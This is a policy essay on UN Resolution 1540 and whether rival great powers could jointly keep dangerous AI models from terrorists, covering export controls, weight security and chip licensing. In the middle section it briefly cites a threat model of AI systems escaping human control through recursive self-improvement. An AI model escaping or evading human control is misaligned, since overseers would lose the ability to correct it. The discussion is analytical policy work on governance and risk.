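# Resolution 1540 and AI: whether rival great powers could jointly keep dangerous systems from non-state actors

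## The gap in the nuclear order and the question for AI

*United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) obliges every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of non-State actors. A footnote defines a non-State actor as any person or organisation that carries out activities covered by the resolution without a state's lawful authority, which includes companies and smugglers as well as terrorists. All fifteen members of the Council voted for the resolution on 28 April 2004, including the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), which kept their own nuclear arsenals.

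In Resolution 1540, rivals agreed to keep non-state actors from getting weapons they held themselves, which makes the resolution relevant to AI. Great powers that compete over AI may refuse to limit their own systems and still have good reason to fear what a terrorist group could do with one. If they could cooperate against terrorists while competing over everything else, they would remove some of the danger without anyone having to disarm. How much they would remove depends on who they would still have to defend against, and with what. The analysis starts with the gap in the weapons rules that the resolution was meant to close.

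### Treaties addressed to states

Before 2004, non-proliferation relied mainly on three treaties. The oldest, which opened for signature in 1968, is the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published online by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Article I forbids the recognised nuclear-weapon states to transfer a nuclear weapon "to any recipient whatsoever", which includes a terrorist group. Its ban on helping others to build a weapon is narrower and covers only help to non-nuclear-weapon states. Those states promise not to receive or make nuclear weapons, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that their civilian nuclear material stays civilian. No article requires a government to criminalise private dealing in nuclear weapons, material or equipment. An engineer who sells enrichment equipment on his own account does not breach the treaty,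 because it binds only states, and whether he breaks a law depends on the country he is in.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 goes a little further. Its members must destroy their stocks or turn them to peaceful use, and must take measures to prohibit and prevent the acquisition of such weapons on their territory, but the convention has no system for verifying that they do. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is the real exception. Its Article VII, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces, requires each member to forbid people and companies ("natural and legal persons") from doing anything the convention forbids the state to do, to back this with criminal penalties, and to apply those penalties to its citizens abroad.

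The gap in the rules on chemical weapons was therefore in how countries carried them out, not in the text. Spence (2005), in *Achieving Effective Action on Universality and National Implementation*, reports that in June 2004, seven years after the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force, only 53 of its 164 members (32%) had comprehensive legislation to carry it out. The convention's secretariat listed mundane causes: governments did not know what the convention required, ranked it low, or had too few resources. This seems the most awkward fact in the pre-2004 record for rules of any kind, because the convention was well drafted and two thirds of its members still fell short.

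 A me-too rule, in the sense of one that copies the convention's duty for some other technology, could fail in the same way.

Some states also remained outside the treaties. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004), in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, count some 189 parties to the nuclear treaty, 151 to the biological one and 164 to the chemical one, when the UN had 191 members. India, Israel and Pakistan stood outside the nuclear treaty, and North Korea had announced that it was leaving. The treaties themselves lacked adequate rules on missiles and other means of delivery. Supplier clubs filled some of these gaps. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, for instance, had 40 member states that followed common guidelines on nuclear exports. According to Ahlström, in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, such clubs could rewrite their informal guidelines quickly and did extend them to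 non-State actors, but few states belonged to them.

Amending the treaties was an unattractive way to close the gap. An amendment to the nuclear treaty needs the approval of a majority of its parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party on the IAEA's board. Even then, it binds only the states that ratify it. Ahlström expected any such attempt to stall in long, politically difficult negotiations.

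### Three cases

On 20 March 1995 the Japanese religious sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* reports that thirteen people eventually died and more than 5,500 were injured. The sect had made the sarin itself, so a ban on transfers between states would not have covered it, and the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force only in 1997. Aum also tried to make biological weapons. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, recounts that this programme failed, even though the sect had the skill to make a nerve agent.

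On Ahlström's account, the attacks of 11 September 2001 changed the diplomatic agenda in a way the Tokyo attack had not, although the hijackers used airliners rather than nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The attacks were evidence that a small group would kill on that scale if it could. Seventeen days later the Security Council adopted Resolution 1373, which imposed general counter-terrorism duties on all states and noted the link between terrorism and the illegal movement of nuclear, chemical and biological materials.

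In the third case, private persons supplied governments, the reverse of the usual worry. In February 2004 the Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan confessed on television to running a network that sold to states' nuclear programmes. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* describes a "privatization of proliferation", in which manufacturers, shippers and brokers provided more and more of the goods and knowledge. Pakistan had never joined the nuclear treaty, so Article I did not bind it. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst also mention the alleged involvement of a company from the United States, which was a party to the treaty.

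Khan said that he had acted alone. Such claims are hard for outsiders to check, and they raise the recurring problem of proxies, which are nominally private groups that a state supports, directs or tolerates.

Khan's confession is better understood as sharpening an existing concern than as producing the resolution. President George W. Bush had asked the UN for a resolution in September 2003, some months before the confession, and Ahlström dates the first revelations about the network to the same year. The Rising Powers Initiative treats the 2001 attacks and the discovery of the network together as the wake-up call. Stimson Center's *UNSCR 1540 at 20 Years* also credits these two shocks, and adds that such united action is hard to imagine today.

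### The defender's problem

A trained AI model consists of weights, the numbers that determine what it does. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. If a model can help its user design a pathogen or break into a power grid, keeping the weights from people who would misuse them starts to look like the problem Resolution 1540 addressed in 2004, when the Security Council required states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors.

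In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish three threats from advanced AI: rival states, rogue actors, and AI systems that escape human control. They propose deterring rival states, which means influencing a government's intentions. For terrorists, who are less predictable, they propose denying the capability instead. They cite Aum, which managed its attack with limited expertise, and argue that step-by-step help from an AI could take a similar group much further, presumably including in biology, where Aum failed.

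Someone might use AI to defend against these threats. Their system is aligned, meaning that it reliably does what its operators intend, but they deliberately keep its abilities below what is technically possible. The system and its operators together are a capability-restricted defender. The question is whether such a defender can protect anyone against adversaries whose AI has no such limits.

The best reason I can find in *Superintelligence Strategy* for accepting the handicap concerns what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems take over AI research completely and build their own successors.

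They give the example of a single AI researcher that works at 100 times human pace and is copied 10,000 times. They judge that with today's safeguards, recursive self-improvement at full speed would make loss of control "highly likely and the default", and add that nobody can safely rehearse its later stages. A developer who believes this has reason to stop short even if its current system behaves well, because that does not guarantee the tenth generation will. The risk of theft is another reason, since the stolen weights of a model that can design a pathogen are dangerous however carefully the original owner used them.

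The handicap matters most against a peer state, one able to build and run AI close to the best in existence. Suppose the recursion speeds up research only tenfold, the modest case that Hendrycks and colleagues consider. The state that runs it makes a decade of progress in a year, leaving a defender that continued at the ordinary pace nine years behind. This is an illustration, not a forecast, of how self-restraint can produce a widening gap. A lead of that size might yield military capabilities that careful patching could not counter, such as a way to locate an opponent's nuclear submarines. A peer state can also attack the defender directly, using its intelligence services to recruit insiders, corrupt a training run or cut the power to a datacentre.

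A small actor (a person, criminal group or terrorist group without a state's resources) has to work with what it can download, rent or steal. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power that goes into a model and its performance on standard tests, and conclude that denying chips to rogue actors limits them substantially. That seems right for a group that wants to train its own model, but less so for a thief who copies finished weights and avoids most of the expense.

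A weak adversary can still be hard to manage. A pathogen multiplies after release, while a treatment takes time to develop. Operators of water and power systems may leave known software flaws unpatched for years, and an attacker needs only one. Hendrycks and colleagues think the attacker has the advantage in both kinds of attack.

Their category of rogue actors also covers more than small actors, since it includes "small pariah states". North Korea, which by their account has stolen billions through hacking, is neither a small actor nor obviously a peer state. A duty modelled on Resolution 1540 would treat North Korea as one of the governments responsible for policing non-state actors.

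### The argument in four steps

The hope that a limited defender might be enough rests on an argument that runs as follows:

1. Small actors with dangerous AI threaten all the great powers.
2. The powers can therefore police them jointly, each on its own territory and with help to the others, without limiting their own programmes.
3. This policing removes most small actors from the field or keeps them weak.
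4. A capability-restricted defender can handle those that remain.

Hendrycks and colleagues defend a view close to the opening steps, that all nations have an interest in limiting what terrorists can do with AI. As a precedent, they cite the nuclear treaty, which they say united the powers to keep fissile material from terrorists. The treaty's text doesn't fit that description well, for the reasons above. Resolution 1540 is the closer precedent, so its record matters here.

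None of the four steps restrains a peer state, which is the harder adversary. Joint policing leaves each power's own programme alone by design, so something else, such as deterrence, a separate agreement or luck, has to keep rival powers from attacking each other. Proxies also blur the line between state and non-state actors, because a seemingly small group backed by a government may have the tools of a peer state.

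People who agree that small actors are dangerous still disagree about whether rival powers could jointly keep dangerous AI from them. Some think joint policing can work because rivals can act on a shared fear while competing elsewhere. Others think rivalry would prevent this because governments will protect useful proxies and distrust one another's enforcement. Still others think AI cannot be controlled as weapons materials are, because model weights are files that anyone with access can copy.

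## How Resolution 1540 works

Whether Resolution 1540 could serve as a model for AI depends partly on what it requires governments to do and what happens if they don't do it. The text the UN Security Council adopted is only a few pages long and consists of a preamble, twelve numbered operative paragraphs and a footnote with three definitions. Ahlström explains that states must do what the Council "decides" they shall do, while its other formulas, such as "calls upon", amount to recommendations. On that reading, nearly all the binding duties on governments are in the first three operative paragraphs.

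### The operative paragraphs

Paragraph 1 prohibits governments from giving "any form of support" to non-State actors that try to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them. Ahlström takes this to include money and goods that could go into a weapon, as well as finished weapons. A government breaks this rule if it pays for a terrorist group's laboratory, but not if it merely fails to notice the laboratory, although it may then have neglected its duties under the next two paragraphs.

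Paragraph 2 requires every state to adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-State actors from doing any of these things. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices, assistance and financing, so that the police can act before a weapon exists and can arrest the person who paid for it. The prohibition covers terrorist purposes "in particular", so it is not limited to terrorism. Some governments have relied on laws against terrorist organisations. In 2006 the 1540 Committee, which includes all fifteen Council members and follows how states carry out the resolution, warned that such laws were too narrow. It also said that export-control laws alone were not enough.

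Paragraph 3 is about the weapons and the materials that go into them, and it asks the most of governments. Each state must:

- account for these items and secure them in production, use, storage and transport;
- protect them physically;
- run border controls and police work that can detect and stop illicit trafficking and brokering;
- control exports, transit, re-export and trans-shipment (the transfer of goods from one carrier to another on the way to a third country), together with the financing, the transport services and the final user, and punish violations.

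The last item went beyond what most exporters did at the time. Asada (2021), in *Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004)*, credits the Council with closing loopholes that the supplier clubs had left open in transit, trans-shipment and financing. He also counts it as an achievement that the duty covers every UN member, not only members of the clubs. This matters because dangerous cargo can change ships at a port in a country that produces none of it.

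Resolution 1540 requires laws, border controls and penalties to be "appropriate", and mostly "effective" too, but it has no test for either. Ahlström notes that this leaves each government to judge its own work, and that the negotiators published no drafting record to help officials interpret the text. Asada points out that the duties also have no deadline, and concludes that technically no state is in breach at any given moment for not having finished. That seems too generous. Paragraph 1 only requires governments to refrain from something, which they can do at once, and a lawyer could argue that states must meet even an undated duty within a reasonable time. But the resolution doesn't give anyone the job of making that argument against a particular government.

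Paragraph 4 creates the 1540 Committee and calls on states to send it a first report within six months, though it does not strictly require them to do so.

Paragraph 5 protects the existing treaties. Nothing in the resolution may conflict with or alter the rights and duties of members of the nuclear, chemical and biological treaties, or change the responsibilities of the IAEA and its chemical counterpart, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Article 103 of the UN Charter gives duties under the Charter precedence over other agreements, so without this clause a government might have argued that the resolution overrode its treaty rights or obligations. The clause meant that countries with civilian nuclear programmes kept their right to them, and that the five permanent members gave up nothing they held under the nuclear treaty.

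The remaining paragraphs use softer language. Paragraph 6 encourages states to draw up control lists, which are lists of goods that need an export licence. Paragraph 7 invites states that can help others to do so. Paragraph 8 calls for wider membership and full implementation of the non-proliferation treaties, but Ahlström observes that it omits the other half of the bargain in those treaties, disarmament by the states that have the weapons. (The preamble does encourage states to carry out disarmament treaties they have joined, but a preamble creates no duties.) Paragraphs 9 and 10 call for dialogue and for joint action against trafficking, within existing law. In the last two paragraphs, the Council says it will monitor implementation closely, take further decisions if necessary, and keep the matter on its agenda.

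### Three definitions in a footnote

The resolution defines a non-State actor as a person or entity not acting under a State's lawful authority. This excludes a government's own weapons scientists and presumably a chemical company that keeps to its licence. A militia acting on secret orders from an intelligence service is a harder case. Paragraph 1 forbids States to give such support, so the orders probably confer no lawful authority. On that reading the militia remains a non-State actor and its sponsor is in breach, though the sponsor would deny having given any orders.

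A footnote to the resolution defines "means of delivery" as missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems that can deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and are "specially designed" to do so. Supplier groups that control missiles usually look at range and payload, but the definition includes neither, so it looks broad. Ahlström thinks "specially designed" removes most of that breadth, because the chemical and biological weapons treaties already ban systems made for those weapons, which leaves little besides nuclear missiles. An ordinary commercial drone seems to fall outside the definition, at least until someone rebuilds it to deliver such weapons. At a Council debate in December 2016, Venezuela's representative warned that drones could spread chemical or biological agents and that Islamic State was already flying them.

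The third definition, of "related materials", determines the scope of paragraph 3. It covers materials, equipment and technology that could help to make the weapons or their means of delivery, if they fall under "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements" or appear on national control lists. Because the definition includes technology, plans can qualify as well as machines.

Asada shows that this gives little help to a government starting from nothing. Among the treaties, only the Chemical Weapons Convention has the kind of list such a government needs. The "arrangements" are apparently the supplier clubs, to which most states don't belong. National lists exist only in countries that already control their exports, so customs officers elsewhere are in effect referred to a list their own government has yet to write. Asada proposes a new resolution that could make the clubs' lists binding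 on all states by referring to UN documents that already reproduce them. The Council needed those documents for its 2006 sanctions on North Korea. According to the United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)*, the Committee neither requires nor endorses any particular list.

### Reports, matrices and experts

The resolution binds all UN members because the Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to the peace, and members have agreed in Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions. Before using its Chapter VII powers, the Council must find that a threat exists. It did so in the opening line of the preamble, which describes the spread of the weapons as a threat to international peace and security.

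Everyday supervision is much gentler than "Chapter VII" suggests. According to UN guidance, the 1540 Committee is not a sanctions committee and does not investigate or prosecute alleged violations. It relies on what governments report to it. The Committee issued guidelines for these national reports in August 2004 and later recruited a small team of outside specialists to assess them (International Peace Institute 2012). That team, now called the Group of Experts, has up to nine members. The Secretary-General appoints them after the Committee approves their recruitment.

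The experts turn the reports into a matrix for each country, a large form in which each field covers one element of the resolution. They add other official government information, including what governments have told international bodies. The country can then comment on the draft. The Committee approves the matrix for its website only if the country agrees with the contents and consents to publication.

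The United Nations' *1540 Matrices* explains that an X in a field means the Committee has found evidence of a relevant measure, which may fall well short of the duty. A question mark means that the laws a country has cited may be incomplete or irrelevant, and a blank means that there is too little information to judge. A country could therefore have an X for border controls because it has a customs act, even if its officers have never enforced the act against a weapons-related cargo. The UN describes the matrices as an aid to implementation, not a measure of compliance. The number of X's is roughly a count of legislation, so it doesn't show how well Resolution 1540 works.

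The experts have little freedom to act independently. The Stimson Center reports that, unlike their counterparts on other Council committees, they have no agreed mandate to approach a government unprompted. They also may not directly suggest how a particular state could best carry out the resolution. As a result, nobody at the UN can tell a small country that its unguarded chemical store matters more than its missing missile law. According to the Stimson Center, the issues that get attention depend on what the government cares about and where it can most easily find help. The Committee must also approve the experts' proposals under a no-objection procedure, so any one of its fifteen members can hold them up.

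A government that wants help writes to the Committee's chair, preferably on a standard template, and the Committee passes the request to possible donors and publishes their offers. UNICRI's *Matchmaking Overview* (2024), from the UN's crime and justice research institute, lists the kinds of training on offer, including licensing procedures, border controls and the identification of controlled goods. The Committee itself offers little beyond help with drafting and planning, and only as far as its resources allow. Money for wider projects comes from voluntary donors. UNODA's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* names the donors to its trust fund, including Japan, Kazakhstan, Norway, the United States and the European Union.

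The closest thing to an inspection is a voluntary peer review, in which countries examine one another's arrangements. Belarus, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan held one in Dushanbe in 2017.

Some governments have wanted the Committee to be more active. In the December 2016 debate, New Zealand's foreign minister, Murray McCully, complained that the Council had been unable to agree that the Committee should take the initiative and offer help, because such an offer might seem to intrude on a state's sovereignty. He also thought it unrealistic to expect the same paperwork from Tuvalu or Nauru as from France (United Nations press record, *Security Council Adopts Resolution 2325 (2016)*, 2016).

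The Council could in principle impose sanctions, but only through a separate decision. Resolution 1887 of 2009, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), provides that breaches of non-proliferation duties shall be brought before the Council, which then determines whether they threaten the peace. A binding resolution needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member, so any of the five permanent members can block sanctions against itself or a friendly state.

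### The mandate from 2004 to 2032

States' duties under the resolution do not expire, but the Council set up the Committee in 2004 for at most two years and has had to renew its mandate since.

| Resolution | Adopted | Committee's mandate ends | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1540 | April 2004 | April 2006 | Creates the duties and the Committee |
| 1673 | April 2006 | April 2008 | Tells the Committee to intensify its efforts |
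| 1810 | 2008 | April 2011 | Calls for a comprehensive review; urges the Committee to match requests for help with offers |
| 1977 | April 2011 | April 2021 | Sets up a formal group of up to eight experts |
| 2325 | December 2016 | Unchanged | Endorses the 2016 review; calls for more help to states and attention to new technology |
| 2663 | November 2022 | November 2032 | Orders two further reviews, the first before December 2027 |

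In Resolution 1673, the Council noted that many states had not reported and asked them to do so "without delay", but, as Ahlström points out, it addressed its binding decisions to its own Committee rather than to those states. It also acknowledged that fully implementing Resolution 1540 would be a long-term task, though Ahlström suspects that some members had expected a quick fix.

Resolution 1977 gave the Committee a ten-year mandate, which suited a task of that kind. The Council adopted it unanimously and asked the Secretary-General for up to eight experts, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate of 1540 Committee for 10 Years* (2011). A 2012 resolution raised the limit to nine. The Council also asked the Committee to consider a technical reference guide, which could have helped define "appropriate" and "effective". According to the Stimson Center, the guide was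 never produced, although model laws and shared practice have filled some of the gap.

The 2016 review led to Resolution 2325. Brian Finlay, the Stimson Center's president, told the Council on the day it adopted the resolution that nine experts could not keep up with 193 member states. The resolution encouraged cooperation with industry, academics and civil society, partly to share the work, but left the experts' powers largely unchanged.

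When the Committee's ten-year mandate ran out in 2021, the next comprehensive review was unfinished, and the Council resorted to short extensions. The last of these, Resolution 2622, extended the mandate to 30 November 2022 (United Nations, 2022). In the debate on that resolution, Russia argued that the Committee should not become "an invigilator, controller or judge" (UN Security Council, meeting record, *Non-proliferation of weapons of mass destruction*, 2022).

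The Council adopted Resolution 2663 on the day the extension expired. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2022), a briefing by an independent organisation that follows the Council, describes most of the text as carried over from earlier resolutions. Mexico, which chaired the Committee, had proposed an annex setting out the experts' role. The Council instead told the Committee to review its guidelines on the experts by 30 April 2023. It also again asked states that had never reported to do so without delay.

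### The Proliferation Security Initiative

Resolution 1540 is separate from the Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States led from 2003, though people sometimes confuse the two. Governments in the Initiative cooperate to stop shipments that they suspect of carrying weapons of mass destruction or their means of delivery. It is voluntary and, according to the Stimson Center, open by invitation only. It targets "states of concern" as well as terrorists. Resolution 1540 works earlier, through domestic law. It requires every government to have rules that keep the cargo from leaving and officers who enforce them.

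An incident in 2002 involving a ship called the So San had shown how little international law allowed a navy to do about weapons on the high seas. In the negotiations over Resolution 1540, the United States asked for authority to intercept and seize such cargoes in transit, but the other members did not accept this. Paragraph 10 calls only for cooperation "consistent with international law", so the resolution gave captains no new right to board foreign ships.

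### A worked example: the broker

Suppose a terrorist group wants a corrosion-resistant pump to make nerve agent, and pays a broker who runs a trading company in a port. A factory in another country makes the pump, which is on that country's control list. The broker plans to buy the pump and ship it through his port to the country where the group has its workshop.

The core of paragraph 2 prohibits non-State actors from acquiring weapons and means of delivery, so it doesn't by itself outlaw buying the pump, which isn't a weapon. Paragraph 3 applies because the pump is "related material". Paragraph 2 also covers the broker, because he assists the group's attempt to make a weapon. Prosecutors would presumably have to show that he knew what the pump was for.

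The exporting country has the first chance to stop the sale of the pump. Under paragraph 3, it must require a licence for the sale and check the end user. The broker's application names a fertiliser plant and has a convincing letterhead. If the licensing officer telephones the plant, the scheme will probably fail. If nobody checks, the pump leaves with a valid licence. Exporting it is even easier from a country without a control list, which the resolution only encourages governments to have.

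The pump now reaches the port. The transit country must control trans-shipment, re-export and brokering, so its police could arrest the broker and its customs officers could open the crate. But the country may never have passed a brokering law because it has no weapons industry and thought the matter irrelevant. In 2006 the Committee insisted that the duties bind such states too, and warned that someone could exploit free-trade zones, where customs checks are often light. Officers may also have the power to inspect but not know what a controlled pump looks like. Or the broker may have chosen this port because its controls are weak, which is a form of security arbitrage.

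Someone also has to finance the pump's purchase and transport it. Paragraph 3 requires states to control both services, and paragraph 2 requires them to ban financing of the group's attempt. These were among the weakest parts of national law in 2006, when only 16 states reported controls on financing such exports. Private firms may do more than the law requires. James Min of the logistics company DHL told the Council in 2016 that his firm screens customers against UN and national lists of restricted people and companies. Such screening will catch a known trafficker, but not a trading company that the broker registered last month, unless something else about the order looks odd.

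Once the ship is at sea, a government participating in the Proliferation Security Initiative might intercept it, if an intelligence service has heard about the cargo and that government has the legal right to board.

At the destination, border guards should find the pump, and the police should already be able to arrest the group for attempting to make a weapon. A government that doesn't control the territory can do neither. A government that knowingly lets the shipment through on the group's behalf has broken paragraph 1 by supporting a non-State actor. The case is harder to classify if an official takes a bribe without his government's knowledge, because the breach is then more naturally seen as the state's failure to enforce its own laws.

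If the pump arrives and investigators later trace it, the exporting country can ask the transit country for its records, and paragraph 10 encourages the transit country to answer. The Committee can't open an inquiry or send inspectors to the port. The transit country's matrix may even correctly show an X for trans-shipment controls, because the country has a law on them. The network will be caught only if at least one of several governments has passed the right law, has trained the right people and is willing to investigate.

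### The Council as a legislator

Resolution 1540 binds all states without asking for their consent, unlike a treaty, which binds only the states that join it. Before 2001, the Security Council had mainly used its Chapter VII powers to respond to particular crises. Resolution 1373 on terrorism, and then Resolution 1540, set general rules with no end date for every country, which looks a lot like legislation.

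Many governments disliked this even when they supported the aim. The permanent members had negotiated the text within a small circle for months, and the wider membership commented on it at an open meeting on 22 April 2004, six days before the vote. According to Ahlström's summary of that debate, most delegations agreed that the draft was important, and most also had reservations about the procedure. Some objected on behalf of their parliaments, which would have to pass laws under an international commitment they had never had a chance to approve. India complained that the Council wanted both to define the non-proliferation rules and to supervise them, and asked, "who will monitor the monitors?"

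The objection also has a legal version. The Charter gives the Council only an advisory role on the general level of states' armaments, and the International Court of Justice has held that states are bound only by arms limits they have accepted. Some lawyers add that Chapter VII is for specific situations, not general dangers.

Ahlström doesn't think these points defeat the resolution. Article 39 of the Charter gives the Council wide discretion over what counts as a threat to the peace, and its wording doesn't confine the Council to a single crisis. Article 41's list of non-military measures is open-ended. He also cites a ruling by the criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia that favoured the Council on general obligations, though the Council had created that tribunal. He concludes only that nothing in the Charter makes the resolution plainly unlawful.

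The political defence is that the gap was urgent and only an exceptional act could close it quickly. Amended treaties, even if they had come in time, might have failed to cover the port a smuggler would choose. This is a good argument for acting through the Council, but a weaker defence of the resolution it wrote, which sets no deadline for the laws it demands. Two years later, the Council described full implementation as a long-term task. An emergency might also have justified temporary rules, with a treaty to replace them, but the Council made the rules permanent and set a time limit only for the Committee.

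The negotiators made some concessions. They dropped the American clause on seizing cargoes, and the final text stresses work through existing international bodies. They did not offer governments an opt-out, which would have reopened the gap.

Ahlström suggests that one practical test of whether states accept such a resolution is whether they carry it out, but he warns that a state's failure to report may not signal an objection, since its ministry may have no one to write the report. India's later conduct is stronger evidence. As a Council member in November 2022, it voted for Resolution 2663, which renewed the committee that monitors Resolution 1540. The United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate of Committee Monitoring Nuclear, Biological, Chemical Weapons* (2022) records India's representative as saying that full implementation of Resolution 1540 had become far more important than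 when the Council first adopted it. India didn't concede by this vote that the Council may legislate whenever it likes, but it was by then helping to run the arrangement it had objected to in 2004.

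## The case for a joint policing duty on AI

On the first of the three views, rival powers could accept for AI roughly the duty they accepted in 2004 for weapons of mass destruction, without needing to trust each other much. The case has four premises: the rivals fear the same small actors, they can police those actors without giving up their own AI programmes, two countries control most of the technology, and rivals have denied weapons to third parties before.

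### A threat that rivals share

The United States and China both want to prevent AI-enabled attacks on their infrastructure and citizens, as Chan argues in *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays that American and Chinese members of an unofficial dialogue published in January 2026. He gives the example of a cyberattack on a large utility or bank that destabilises a country's energy or financial system. He is particularly worried about biological weapons. An AI tool without safeguards could help a group plan the work, obtain materials and perhaps disperse the pathogen, a step that he says would otherwise hold many attackers back.

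The shared interest is easiest to see in biology. An infection that starts in one country can reach the other within days, so neither government can assume that terrorists who attack its rival with a pathogen will harm only its rival.

The risk of mistaken blame is another, perhaps better, reason to cooperate. Chan points out that a group could attack one country and make the attack look as if it came from another. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI may make attacks harder to trace, and that doubt about the culprit could lead to escalation between great powers. Even a government indifferent to its rival's losses has reason to care, because it could end up in a confrontation over something a few criminals did from its territory.

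The shared interest does not cover everything on Chan's list of dangers, which also includes deepfakes and misinformation. Governments disagree about what counts as misinformation, and some may not mind if a rival suffers from it. Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese contributors, would restrict cooperation to specific high-risk uses such as cyber intrusion and the misuse of biology. Another, Zheng Lefeng, writes that the two countries have "highly overlapping threat perceptions", but he also lists "differing threat perceptions" among the reasons their first official AI talks, in 2024, produced nothing substantial. Both statements can be true if the governments agree about terrorists with pathogens but disagree about much else, in which case the premise supports a narrow duty.

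### A bargain that leaves national programmes alone

Great powers have rarely agreed to hold back a weapon they wanted. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, reviewed arms-control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no case in which major powers accepted verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The powers renounced biological weapons in 1972, but they already had nuclear weapons, and British analysts thought biological weapons added almost nothing to those as a deterrent. The United States signed a treaty limiting missile defences and left it once such defences began to look workable.

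They do see a strong precedent for non-proliferation combined with norms of use, which they call "NPT+" after the nuclear treaty. Under NPT+, a few powers keep the technology, deny it to everyone else, and agree among themselves on how to use it. These powers compensate those left out, for instance by letting them use AI systems over the internet without giving them the weights.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give several reasons why powerful states find such a bargain easier to accept than limits on themselves. It protects their lead. Cheating also matters less, because the tenth state to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power far less than the first did. Governments can track goods across borders without inspecting each other's facilities. If the agreement collapses suddenly, no great power will have disarmed while its rival has not.

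Halting AI development would require much more than a joint policing duty, as a published draft treaty shows. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading AI chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. The draft also includes export controls to keep chips from those outside the coalition. A joint policing duty would adopt the export controls but not the halt, for which Scher and colleagues admit there is no political will.

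Under NPT+, a club of states denies the technology to other states, and Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that this would entrench a division between haves and have-nots. Resolution 1540 instead puts the same duty on every state and denies the weapons only to non-State actors. An AI counterpart might therefore cause less resentment, at least in principle. But it would be harder to monitor than a club of states, since a national weapons programme is easier to notice than a dozen people with a rented server.

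A joint policing duty seems to need some verification, though less than a ban on states' own weapons does. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) examined five security arrangements, though not Resolution 1540, and concluded that robust verification is essential. Their clearest example of failure is the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors and did not detect the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme. But the Soviet Union expected to gain by breaking a promise about its own weapons, whereas a government that neglects to police terrorists usually gains nothing unless it has a use for them. Such a government may still do too little because it is lazy or short of money, and its neighbours will bear some of the harm.

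The standard of security could be lower too. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to be able to keep their weights from well-resourced terrorists and from insiders who would leak them on principle. They consider it implausible to keep out the most capable states as well. That could take years, and it would drive away foreign researchers. At most American AI companies, they write, Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the research staff. The lower standard suits joint policing because the two powers can leave their spying on each other out of the agreement. But if one state steals a model from the other, terrorists can then try to steal it from whichever country protects it less carefully.

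### Two countries and a few chokepoints

American and Chinese laboratories develop the vast majority of the best models, according to Chan, and the most powerful computing clusters are in the same two countries. The two governments could therefore cover most frontier AI development by regulating companies on their own territory. The Security Council could not rely on so few governments in 2004, because dangerous chemicals and pathogens were in laboratories and factories all over the world.

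The supply chain for advanced chips is narrower still. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that only one company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. When they wrote, the computing power for many frontier systems cost around $100 million by their estimate, far more than most small actors can afford. They also see an advantage in companies doing most of the work on AI. States break treaties and often get away with it, but even a country with little AI of its own can fine a multinational billions of dollars.

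Hendrycks and colleagues base their non-proliferation plan on this concentration. They propose that governments treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. A seller would apply for a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned resale, and officials would visit the buyer to check that the chips were still there. A chip can also estimate its own position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several landmarks. That is usually enough to tell which country it is in, and it could shut down if it is in the wrong one.

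Under the plan, companies would also restrict access to model weights and vet their staff, while governments would agree never to allow anyone to publish the weights of a model as capable as an expert virologist. Companies that offer AI to the public would have to detect and refuse malicious requests, much as firms that make synthetic DNA screen orders for known pathogens.

The weak point in this premise is that few organisations can build a frontier model but many can run one. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that a single use may cost only a few cents. It is also disputed whether anyone can keep control of a model's weights once they exist. Even if the two governments can, their hold on the technology may be temporary. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China both stopped advancing, the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years. Under joint policing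 neither would stop, so both might keep their lead. But if today's best model can help someone make a pathogen, a developer in a third country could have an equally dangerous one within a few years, however far ahead the leaders have moved.

### The superpowers and the nuclear treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, during the Cold War. Their cooperation is the main historical support for the idea that rivals can jointly deny a weapon to others.

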